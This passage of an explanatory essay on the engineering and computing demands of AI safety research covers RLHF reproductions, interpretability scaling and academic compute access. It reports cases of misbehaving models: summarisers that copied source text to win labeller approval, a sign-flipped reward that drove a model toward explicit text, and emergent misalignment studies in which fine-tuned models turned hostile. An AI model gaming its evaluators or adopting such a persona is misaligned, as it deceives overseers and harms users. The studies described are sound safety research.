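The last part is the penalty for drift. The model's actual reward for a summary is

R = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

where r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability that the model in training would write this summary, p_old is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a summary has 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and training has made each one 20 per cent more likely. The whole summary is then 1.2 to the 40th power, or about 1,470, times more likely than before, and the logarithm of that is 7.3. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the penalty is 0.36. The model gains from the change only if it raises the reward model's score by more than that.

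The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training models with penalties of different strengths. The summaries improved with a strong penalty, but with a very weak one the reward model's scores kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less and less, until high scores predicted that people would dislike the text.

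Choosing β is difficult because runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes drifted by very different amounts. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues wrote a controller that adjusts β by at most 2 per cent at a time, raising it when the model has drifted further than intended and lowering it when the model has drifted less.

### A flipped sign and copied sentences

While tidying their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded most for the text that labellers liked least. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original language model, so the model kept writing natural English. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The team was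 asleep during training and noticed the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt training, just as any worker at a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

A crash would have woken someone or at least ended the run, but this program ran to the end, executing its code exactly as written. The mistake wasted one night in 2019. In a run of 320 GPU-days on 32 chips, a similar mistake could go unnoticed for ten days.

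The other failure, which did not come from a bug, was that the summarising models mostly copied their source texts. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. The team found this worrying and checked what the models were writing. On Reddit posts, 71 per cent of the sentences came straight from the original, and on news articles 98 per cent did. A trivial program that copied the first three sentences beat the trained model 55 to 45 on Reddit posts and 60 to 40 on news.

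Copying made summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model's were accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copied text because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Given four summaries, two researchers picked the same one about 60 per cent of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The model had learned to produce what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. This is why Stiennon and colleagues spent so much effort on training labellers. They also chose Reddit over news as their main task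 because simple copying does too well on news.

### Reproducing the 2017 paper

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz recounts rebuilding the 2017 system from its published description, a side project he took on to improve his machine-learning skills. He expected it to take three months, which he considered pessimistic, but it took eight. Some of the delay came from other things in his life, but much of it came from debugging. Getting the system to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version.

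One fault delayed him by a couple of months. He had rescaled the images going into the game-playing network but forgotten to do the same for the reward model, and he had also rescaled the rewards incorrectly. The reward model's accuracy looked fine. He found the cause only because a small change to the input improved training far more than he could explain, and he investigated why. Another time, he corrected a real error in his code and training stopped working altogether. For several months he also missed a fault in how parts of the program ran in parallel, because its only symptom was a slight, steady loss of speed.

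Each of Rahtz's tests of an idea could take ten hours, while an ordinary programmer can see the result of a fix in seconds. Instead of trying the first fix that came to mind, he learned to spend half an hour or more listing possible causes and then run the one experiment that would best tell them apart. He also began to keep a detailed log of his thoughts and results, since he sometimes had to compare runs that were weeks apart.

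Rahtz used 442 hours on graphics chips, 7,700 processor-core hours on Google's cloud service and 1,500 hours on his university's machines, each with 4 to 16 cores. The cloud services cost him about $850. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of training one Atari player at about $25 for computing and $36 for labelling, so Rahtz spent about 34 times the computing cost of one successful run. The published figure is correct, but it leaves out the failed runs that come first, which take up most of an engineer's time.

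He also discovered late that a successful run could be luck. Settings he had trusted for the simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, worked in only one of three repeats. After that he had to run everything several times. For Pong, testing each idea took three ten-hour runs on 16 processors, or 480 processor-hours.

### Details that decide results

Rahtz was learning as he went, and an expert would have wasted less time, but researchers with much more experience found the same sensitivity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had already reported that results vary with the random seed, the settings and whose code people use.

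Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found the source of some of that variation. They compared PPO with its predecessor TRPO, which the 2017 team had used for its robots. Both algorithms limit how much the program can change in one step. PPO does this with a simpler formula, which most people believed explained its better scores.

The standard PPO program also contained nine small additions that the TRPO programs lacked. For example, it divided rewards by a running measure of their spread, cut off extreme inputs, and set the network's starting values in a particular way. The PPO paper mentioned these additions only briefly, if at all.

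They had enough computing power to test four of the additions in every combination, for 16 versions of the program. They trained each version on two simulated walking robots, with five random seeds and a range of learning rates (how far each update moves the network). Three of the four additions were necessary for the best scores. They then removed the additions from PPO and added similar ones to TRPO. The additions affected the final score much more than the choice between the two algorithms did.

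A scientist who compared the two programs without knowing about the extras would have credited the new formula with gains that came mostly from the extras. Safety experiments can go wrong in the same way if a team tests its own carefully tuned method against a rival method in somebody's old code. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports on a much larger search of more than 250,000 experiments. One surprising finding was how much performance depends on the way an untrained program picks its first actions.

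These studies used simulated robots, so they don't prove that language models are as delicate. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence about language models. It describes an open reproduction of the 2020 summarising system and lists more than 20 details that mattered. One is the marker that tells a model where a text ends. Programmers often use the same marker to pad short examples, and training then ignores it, so the model never learns to stop. Another is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. If dropout stays on, the same summary gets a different probability each time, which spoils the penalty for drift.

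The first open reproduction of OpenAI's human-feedback results came in 2024, although OpenAI had published its comparison data in 2020. The reproduction's models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. That comparison favored the new models, which were about two and five times as large. But the reproduction also confirmed that larger models gain more from training on human feedback, using four random seeds and a single learning rate throughout.

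### Which skill was scarce

The idea behind RLHF was older than any of these papers. Christiano and colleagues used a formula that statisticians had published in 1952, and they acknowledged that by 2012 others had used human preferences to train programs on much simpler tasks. They described their main contribution as making the approach work with modern deep learning. Much of the remaining work was building and debugging, which is good evidence that a safety team working on RLHF in 2018 would gain a lot from another engineer.

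The experiments also seem to have needed engineers who could do more than ordinary software work, such as building a labelling website. They had to find errors that don't crash a program, such as an unscaled input. By 2020 the teams also needed people who could spread several large models over many chips, a skill that became far more important in later experiments.

But the papers can't show that good research ideas were plentiful, because they describe an idea that worked and leave out any that the teams tried and dropped. They also can't show whether safety researchers should have been working on RLHF, a question that engineering couldn't settle. RLHF was, in Catherine Olsson's terms, a problem ready for engineers, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

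Even in these papers, some of the most important steps were matters of judgement. Somebody had to see that a 96 per cent preference over human writers was a bad sign, and somebody had to decide that news articles were the wrong test. Engineers may well have helped make these decisions, so the decisions are better evidence of which skills the work required than of which job title.

Rahtz had hoped that the project would make him a better researcher. After eight months he felt that he was a much better engineer but hardly a better researcher, because the paper had supplied the idea and he had never had to choose one. This is one person's impression, but it supports Jan Leike's objection that reimplementing papers is a better test of engineering than of research. Rahtz thought that someone who wants to improve at research might do better to read influential papers and write critical summaries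 of them. For someone who wants both skills, he suggested finding an interesting paper with clean code and trying to extend it.

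## How large language models changed the engineering work

Matthew Rahtz could rebuild a human-feedback system on his own because its networks were small. In late 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI applied the same method to models too large to train on a single chip. Andy Jones had just claimed, in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, that even a prototype now took serious engineering. Three papers from that period describe the work in enough detail to test his claim.

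At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues looked for simple ways to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). Bai, Jones and colleagues then trained an assistant on human preferences (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Andy Jones worked on both Anthropic papers. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

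### Fitting a model onto many chips

The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues stored each one as a two-byte number, plus a more precise four-byte copy. Their training algorithm, Adam, also needs two running averages per parameter, which normally take four bytes each. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 2,450 gigabytes. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, a team would need at least 31 chips to store the model during training, before adding the other networks that RLHF uses.

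Engineers can put different layers on different chips, or split the large tables of numbers inside each layer across chips. Either way, the chips constantly exchange partial results, so one slow or failed chip can hold up all the others. Small rounding errors in two-byte numbers can also build up until training breaks down. One of Askell's co-authors, Tom Henighan, managed the computing cluster, helped build the distributed training system and researched this kind of numerical instability.

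Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 originally. This safety work still needed hardware that could hold the whole model. The team used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters throughout, partly because one with 175 billion trained less stably and would have greatly increased the computing needed.

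### Generating text and tracking runs

Researchers study a language model's behavior by collecting its answers, which is slow because the model generates one token at a time. Askell and colleagues left their largest model out of one comparison on code because generating the samples took too much computing. To measure toxic language, they generated 25 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, or 25,000 texts. Using all of the roughly 100,000 available prompts would have required about 2.5 million. An engineer who makes generation faster therefore lets a team investigate more questions.

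The work also includes keeping track of experiments. Ouyang and colleagues compared seven learning rates for each of their two smaller models and five for the largest. They did a similar search for the models from which reinforcement learning would start, with five learning rates for each smaller model and three for the largest. That comes to 32 runs, and they searched over other settings too. A team that loses track of which code and data produced which model can't trust the comparison. At Anthropic, Jones and Kamal Ndousse built plotting and monitoring systems along with the reinforcement-learning infrastructure.

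### Labels every week

Ziegler and colleagues had stopped collecting labels during training, but Bai and colleagues partly resumed the practice. About once a week, they retrained the preference model (their name for the reward model) and the assistant on new comparisons. Crowdworkers then talked to the new assistant, choosing between two replies at each turn. Within a week, the team had to train both models, evaluate the results and serve the assistant fast enough for people to use. Workers preferred assistants trained this way, even when the team held the amount of data fixed.

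OpenAI got more data from each labeller by having its roughly 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, rank four to nine outputs for each prompt. Ranking nine outputs yields up to 36 comparisons, because each output can be paired with eight others.

However, good engineering may not fix a mistake in the design of the labels. To collect harmlessness data, Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of its two replies, so the conversations became steadily more harmful. Bai and colleagues concluded that this was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. The model learned from the data to avoid harmful requests, but rarely how to respond to them constructively.

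Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) reduced the need for such labels. The researchers started with an assistant trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, then used feedback from an AI model to make it harmless. This replaces some of the work of managing people with running models, so fast generation matters even more.

### Who got the credit

The papers' author lists grew along with the models.

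| Paper | Largest model | Authors | Credit for engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Small networks | 6 | No roles given |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | 52 billion parameters | 22 | Three "core infrastructure" contributors, six "core research" contributors |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 175 billion parameters | 20 | Thanks to ten named people and the supercomputing team, none of the ten an author |
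| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 52 billion parameters | 31 | 17 authors with some credit for engineering, infrastructure or the labelling interface |

The 2022 Anthropic paper shows most clearly how the work was divided. Yuntao Bai ran most of the RLHF experiments, using systems that many other people had built. Of the 17 authors with some engineering credit, eight are credited with little else, including the people who managed the cluster, sped up text generation and wrote the PPO code. In 2017, researchers could produce a paper without such specialists, or at least without naming them.

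Author counts are a crude measure, though, because companies have different rules for who counts as an author. Anthropic included the people who trained the underlying models, while OpenAI put its infrastructure staff, including Daniel Ziegler, in the acknowledgements. Going by the author lists alone, InstructGPT would seem to have needed fewer engineers than Anthropic's smaller model.

The labels "research" and "infrastructure" are also unreliable. Askell and colleagues list Ben Mann as a core research contributor, but he built most of the labelling interface and the software behind it. This fits Jones's remark that Anthropic drew no hard line between the two jobs.

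The lists also give little evidence that engineers made up a growing share of the team. The 2022 paper lists all 22 people from the 2021 paper and nine new ones, only three of whom are credited with work on infrastructure, engineering or training systems. One reason may be that a team can reuse a training system. In a hypothetical case where building one takes 12 months of an engineer's time and each experiment then takes half a month, the first four experiments take an average of 3.5 months each, including the time to build the system. Over 24 experiments, the average falls to one month. A team in its first year, as Anthropic was when Jones wrote, would feel the shortage of engineers most.

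### Why researchers didn't just use small models

Small models sometimes can't answer the same questions, which helps justify all this effort. Bai and colleagues, for example, measured whether training a model to be helpful and harmless made it worse at ordinary language tasks. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters generally got worse, but those with 13 and 52 billion mostly improved. A team with only small models would have concluded that safety training makes models worse at these tasks, and might have warned companies about a trade-off that disappears in larger models.

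But size mattered less for other results. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so a team could have learned a lot about whether human feedback works from the smaller model. Before running a large experiment, a team has to judge whether scale is likely to change the answer. This is a research judgement, but it determines how much engineering the project needs.

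### Interpretability grows up

Interpretability went through a similar change a little later. Its early papers needed relatively little engineering, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). In October 2023 the company's interpretability team published a study of a very small model, and in May 2024 it applied the same technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model several orders of magnitude larger. The technique uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe a model's internal signals as combinations of a few "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a forum summary of a discussion among the researchers, reports that the mathematics is fairly simple and that the hard part was the engineering, such as deciding how to divide the autoencoder's parameters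 among several chips.

Even shuffling the data became a serious problem. An autoencoder has to see its training examples in random order, or it learns patterns from the order itself. By the 2023 study, the team had 100 billion examples of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. In the first version of the program, every job read the entire dataset and kept its own share, which took hours and eventually days.

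In the new method, each job reads one slice of the data, shuffles it and divides it among, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the next hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth still needs shuffling, so the procedure repeats until the pieces fit in one machine's memory. For a 100-terabyte dataset and jobs that can each hold 100 gigabytes, the old method needs 1,000 jobs that each read the whole dataset, or 100,000 terabytes of reading. The new method takes three passes over the data, or 300 terabytes.

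Anthropic's team had found the basic method in a blog post and extended it, and did not claim that the work was original. A data engineer who knew nothing about interpretability could therefore have solved the problem.

The team also had difficulty showing researchers what each feature responds to. It wanted example texts for millions of features, drawn from 100 million tokens. The examples for any one feature were scattered across the dataset, so each job loaded far more data than it needed. The team fixed this by adding a step that grouped the data by feature before the final calculation.

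The post is a recruitment advertisement that predicts engineering will be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability. Its examples are specific enough to be convincing about Anthropic. The team had 18 members and wanted at least five more senior engineers and two managers. A few months earlier, members had estimated in Transformer Circuits Thread (2024), where the team publishes its work, that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Anthropic's needs therefore made up a large part of the demand.

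The team also waited until a research idea had shown some success before investing heavily in infrastructure, since many ideas fail. This matters for the choice between the two jobs because the demand for engineers depended on researchers having already found something worth scaling up.

Even with the larger autoencoders, the team said it had no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, praised the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet but had reservations about the work. A commenter who shared some of them said that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments, but not the scaling experiment itself. If so, outsiders could still do important work on this question without a large engineering team.

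### What one person can now do

Larger models also made some experiments easier. Once somebody has trained a capable model, a safety experiment may need only some well-written text. Catherine Olsson, by then at Anthropic, and Jared Kaplan wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all. Askell and colleagues placed this text in front of each question and found that it made their models more helpful, honest and harmless, with little or no loss of ability in the largest ones.

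Free software has reduced the work further, even for researchers who want to retrain a model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, maintains TRL, a library of ready-made programs for training on human preferences. TRL works with LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's parameters fixed and trains small additions to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA typically trains two tables of 4,096 by 16, which together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many. By the same accounting as for InstructGPT, training all of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 98 gigabytes of memory, while LoRA takes about 15, which fits on one good graphics card.

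One of the biggest savings came from mathematics. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. In RLHF the model's reward is r − β × ln(p_new / p_old), and the model that maximises it on average satisfies

r = β × ln(p_new / p_old) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from another, and only that gap matters for predicting preferences. The model's probabilities can therefore serve as the scores. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made answer A 55 times more likely than before and answer B 55 times less likely. The two logarithms are 4 and −4, so the gap between the scores is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.69.

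Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two networks, where Stiennon and colleagues used four, and it generates no text during training. In its basic form it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it does not replace Anthropic's weekly cycle of collecting new comparisons and retraining. But a student can run it on one chip without implementing proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2022 Anthropic paper, found the public interpretability tools frustrating after he left the company. In 2022 he released TransformerLens, whose design borrows from Anthropic's internal software. It loads dozens of open-weight models and lets a researcher record or change the signals inside them with a few lines of code. It works best on models much smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet.

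In 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) released Inspect, software for evaluating models. A researcher supplies the questions, the method for answering them and the scoring rule. Inspect sends the questions to the models in parallel, keeps logs and can run an agent's commands in an isolated environment. Previously, each researcher had to write their own code for these tasks.

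These tools also hide the kind of details that Huang and colleagues listed, so anyone using a library accepts its developers' choices on all of them. Users therefore need enough engineering knowledge to notice when a default setting has caused a surprising result.

### Experiments on agents since 2024

The 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment* shows that an influential experiment can need little infrastructure. Jan Betley and seven co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, so they did not have to handle the model's parameters. On the paper's main test, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions about a fifth of the time. The effect went away when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. This comparison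 was the clever part of the experiment and required little extra programming.

Tests of agents take more work to build. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program based on Inspect. One model plays the user and simulates the tools that the tested model calls, and another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour with minutes of hands-on work. Someone still has to read transcripts to check the scores.

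When a test needs a real environment, much of the effort can go into human work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, built seven research-engineering tasks for *RE-Bench* (2024) and asked 61 experts to attempt them so it could compare agents with people. Their 71 eight-hour attempts took 568 hours of skilled work. The project needed people who could design fair tasks and recruit experts, which takes different skills from dividing a model among chips.

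### Where heavy engineering is still needed

Jones was right about the kind of work Anthropic did in 2021, and the claim still holds for three kinds of project. Teams that change how the largest models learn need people who understand distributed training, and so do teams that study the internal workings of such models at full scale, as Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet shows. Putting safety measures into a company's products also still takes a lot of engineering.

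Much other empirical work no longer needs a specialist. One person can fine-tune an open-weight model of moderate size, study its internal activations, or query a commercial model through an API. These projects involve less work on training systems and more on choosing comparisons and checking results. Newcomers to them need sound programming skills but not a production engineer's experience.

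## Computing power and the prospects of a university career

One person can now run many safety experiments with free software, but the experiments still require chips, and PhD students are limited to those their university can spare. The companies that build the leading models have far more. Anyone choosing a PhD therefore has to ask whether safety research done at a university can still matter.

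### How big the gap is

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, called the problem the "compute divide". They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and found that large technology firms and universities in the world's top 50 had increased their share of papers at major AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012. Less prestigious universities had fallen behind both for lack of computing power.

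*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap in computing power between universities and companies. From a database of about 650 notable machine-learning models, it selected the quarter that used the most computing power for their time. Academic labs built about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. At NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with a company author reported hardware five times as powerful as teams without one. The NeurIPS figure is less certain, because the study gives its sample as 2,333 papers in one place and 519 in another.

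Universities have since almost stopped building notable models on their own. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, and universities working alone produced one.

Few safety researchers need to build a leading model, though, so the computing power available to students matters more. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students, what they could use for a single experiment. They could typically use four chips for a few days at a time, and 85 per cent had no money for cloud computing. Some waited two or three days for a free chip. At 41 per cent of the respondents' institutions, a single job could not run across several machines, which makes models with more than about 7 billion parameters hard to handle.

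The survey was small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack. But its results are consistent with those of a larger study. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Among the papers that reported how many chips they used, the median was four.

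Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to train several models from scratch on such hardware. They timed a few training steps and extrapolated to the full run. The table gives their results, in days, for three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The RTX 3090 is a gaming chip that then cost $1,300. The A100, a data-centre chip, cost $19,000, and the H100 is its faster successor.

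| Model | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

The figure of 18 days assumes well-chosen settings. With the software's defaults, training the same model on the same four chips would take 41 days. Khandelwal and colleagues always compiled the program and used faster routines for the chips. They then tried combinations of memory-saving methods, such as dividing the model's data among the chips, and kept the quickest. These settings sped up training more than doubling the number of chips would have. A PhD student therefore has good reason to learn some engineering, particularly in a group with few chips.

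Companies are pulling further ahead in computing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined the hardware reported in papers at three leading language-processing conferences and found that the median paper's largest set-up became about 14 times as powerful between 2020 and 2025. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computing used to train notable models doubled roughly every five months over the same period. Five years of growth at that rate would multiply the total by about 4,000. A researcher with the median set-up could have kept pace only by running each experiment about 300 times as long.

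### Whether the gap shows in published research

Universities still produce most AI papers. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) gives an affiliation for 23,341 AI preprints from 2024. Academics alone wrote 64 per cent of these, mixed teams 27 per cent and companies alone 8 per cent.

One reason is that most research on large models starts after somebody else has trained them. Hao and colleagues classed only 13 per cent of the papers they studied as work on the original training run, and only these used significantly more chips than the rest. Nearly half were about running finished models, and about a third were about adapting them. Researchers most often used Meta's open-weight Llama models. The median of four chips is probably too low, because authors leave out hardware they used for discarded experiments. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper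 with its author's own account, 46 per cent of authors had used more chips than the paper reported.

Having more chips also helps less than one might expect. Chen and colleagues ranked papers by the hardware their authors reported. In 2020 to 2023, the top fifth accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the total computing capability but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. Of these papers, 14.5 per cent were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others. After adjusting for topic, year and other differences, papers with ten times the hardware ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations.

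These results should reassure someone who wants an academic career, but they are weaker evidence about how much that career would help AI safety. Citations measure other researchers' attention, which may have little to do with whether a result makes AI safer. Researchers with four chips also choose questions they can study with four chips, so the data leave out projects that needed more computing power than they had. Most academics who answered Khandelwal and colleagues' survey wanted to run more expensive experiments than they could.

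### What stays inside the companies

The pessimistic case is that the missing projects are the ones that matter most for safety. The most serious risks probably come from the most capable models, and outsiders know least about how companies train those models or use them internally before release. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of training for several of the largest models.

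A student who suspects that a particular stage of training teaches models to hide their mistakes can't test the idea on a commercial model if she doesn't know what that stage involves. She also can't observe an unreleased model that a company already uses to write its own code. Bai and colleagues found that safety training made small models worse at ordinary tasks and large ones better, so testing a smaller model may give her the wrong answer.

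Companies also share less of their work. Besiroglu and colleagues checked 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. They estimated that all-academic teams released their code about 81 per cent of the time and all-company teams about 49 per cent.

More chips would solve only part of the problem, because universities would also have to find people to run them. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running a large cluster is a discipline of its own and that companies employ specialists to do it, while PhD students usually work alone or in small teams.

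The pessimistic case depends on results from weaker or older models carrying over poorly to the newest ones, which would leave much academic safety research out of date or misleading by the time it is published. If the results mostly carry over, a university researcher can learn a great deal from models that anyone can obtain.

### Four kinds of access

How much a researcher can learn about a model also depends on the kind of access she has.

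| Access | What a researcher can do | What she can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Paying to send questions to a commercial model | Test its behaviour, build agents with it, compare versions | See or change anything inside it |
| Paying the company to fine-tune the model | Train it on her own examples and test the result | See its parameters, or start from a version without safety training |
| Downloading an open-weight model | Inspect its internal signals, retrain it, remove its safety training | Repeat the original training, unless the developer publishes the data and code |
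| Working for the company | Study unreleased versions and the original training data | Publish without the company's agreement |

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models released in 2025. The most common way to release them was through a paid interface, used for 45, and the second most common was as open weights without restrictions on use. Some of the downloadable models are strong. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters.

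Access schemes can make research cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outside researchers free credits for their models. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted companies to go further and adopt standard rules for controlled access, so that outsiders could examine a model closely without getting a copy. They left open how companies should prevent misuse and how to stop well-known universities from getting most of the places.

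### Emergent misalignment inside and outside OpenAI

Researchers without inside access can still make discoveries about a company's models, as the insecure-code experiment showed in 2025. Jan Betley and his co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it became hostile on unrelated topics, an effect they called emergent misalignment. None of them worked for OpenAI. Betley and Owain Evans, who led the work, were at Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, and other authors were at University College London, the University of Toronto and Warsaw University of Technology. They adapted their 6,000 training examples from a dataset that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues had used the year before to study hidden behaviour.

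The training was cheap. In 2024, OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-4o. If each example had about 300 tokens, one pass through all 6,000 would have used 1.8 million tokens and cost $45. Matthew Rahtz's reproduction, including failed runs, cost 34 times as much in computing as one successful run. At that ratio, the whole effort would have cost about $1,500, less than a tenth of the price of one A100. This rough estimate leaves out the comparison models, the cost of generating and grading the answers, and the authors' salaries.

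Betley and colleagues also tried open-weight models, including a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. The effect appeared in these models too but was generally weaker. A team that had tested only Qwen might have dismissed it as a minor oddity, so access to GPT-4o mattered, even though OpenAI did all the computing for that model.

The team couldn't answer two important questions about GPT-4o. They only had access to the model after its safety training, so they couldn't tell whether that training had helped cause the effect. They also couldn't look inside the model to see what had changed.

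A team at OpenAI could do both. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reproduced emergent misalignment and then found it in GPT-4o after training the model on bad advice about health, law, car repair and five other subjects. That part needed no special access, and an outside group could have paid for it.

OpenAI had a version of GPT-4o that it had trained to answer every request, with no safety training. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned this version and the ordinary one on the same bad examples, the two became about equally misaligned. They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. It became misaligned too, more so in the version without safety data. Because the model received only a score, it could not simply have copied a malicious tone from examples.

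Finally, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Sonnet, on part of GPT-4o's original training data, which outsiders don't have. It broke the model's internal signals down into combinations of 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they strengthened each one to see whether the model misbehaved, and narrowed the list to ten. They called the most influential a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained models. They also found that further training on about 200 harmless examples reversed the misalignment.

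Researchers outside the companies also studied the mechanism. In June 2025, the same month as OpenAI's paper, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and their colleagues reported a similar direction in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They could not check for it in GPT-4o, so only OpenAI could show that the mechanism operated in a model that millions of people used.

Later work has stayed within a university's reach. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA with training all of a model's parameters. Most of the experiments use the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They cover versions with and without training as an assistant, and compare harmful examples with matching harmless ones. By the accounting used above for InstructGPT, storing the model and training it with LoRA takes about 70 gigabytes, which just fits on one A100 if working memory is not counted.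 Training every parameter takes about 450 gigabytes, or at least six A100s. The typical academic with four chips could easily do the LoRA training but would need memory-saving tricks or a better-equipped department to train every parameter.

Emergent misalignment is only one case, and people remember it because the research succeeded. It does show that researchers can discover something important about a model without having the best access to it. A small outside team noticed the effect before OpenAI's staff, who had every advantage in studying GPT-4o. OpenAI's staff then produced the best evidence about its cause in that model.

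### Public and charitable computing

A student whose department has few chips can apply for computing time elsewhere. In the United States, the main public source of computing power for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which has operated as a pilot since January 2024. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, together with a centre in Texas, and in November it was still working out how a permanent service would run.

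An older programme, ACCESS, allocates time on national supercomputers to research in any science. It approves small requests quickly and reviews large ones competitively, so a student can start without writing a long proposal. But its current funding ends in 2027, and a student who begins a PhD in 2026 will need chips until about 2031, so they can't safely rely on either programme for the whole degree.

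Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the American universities with the highest research activity made up about 71 per cent of users of these public national systems and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer worry that people at other institutions may not know how to apply for it.

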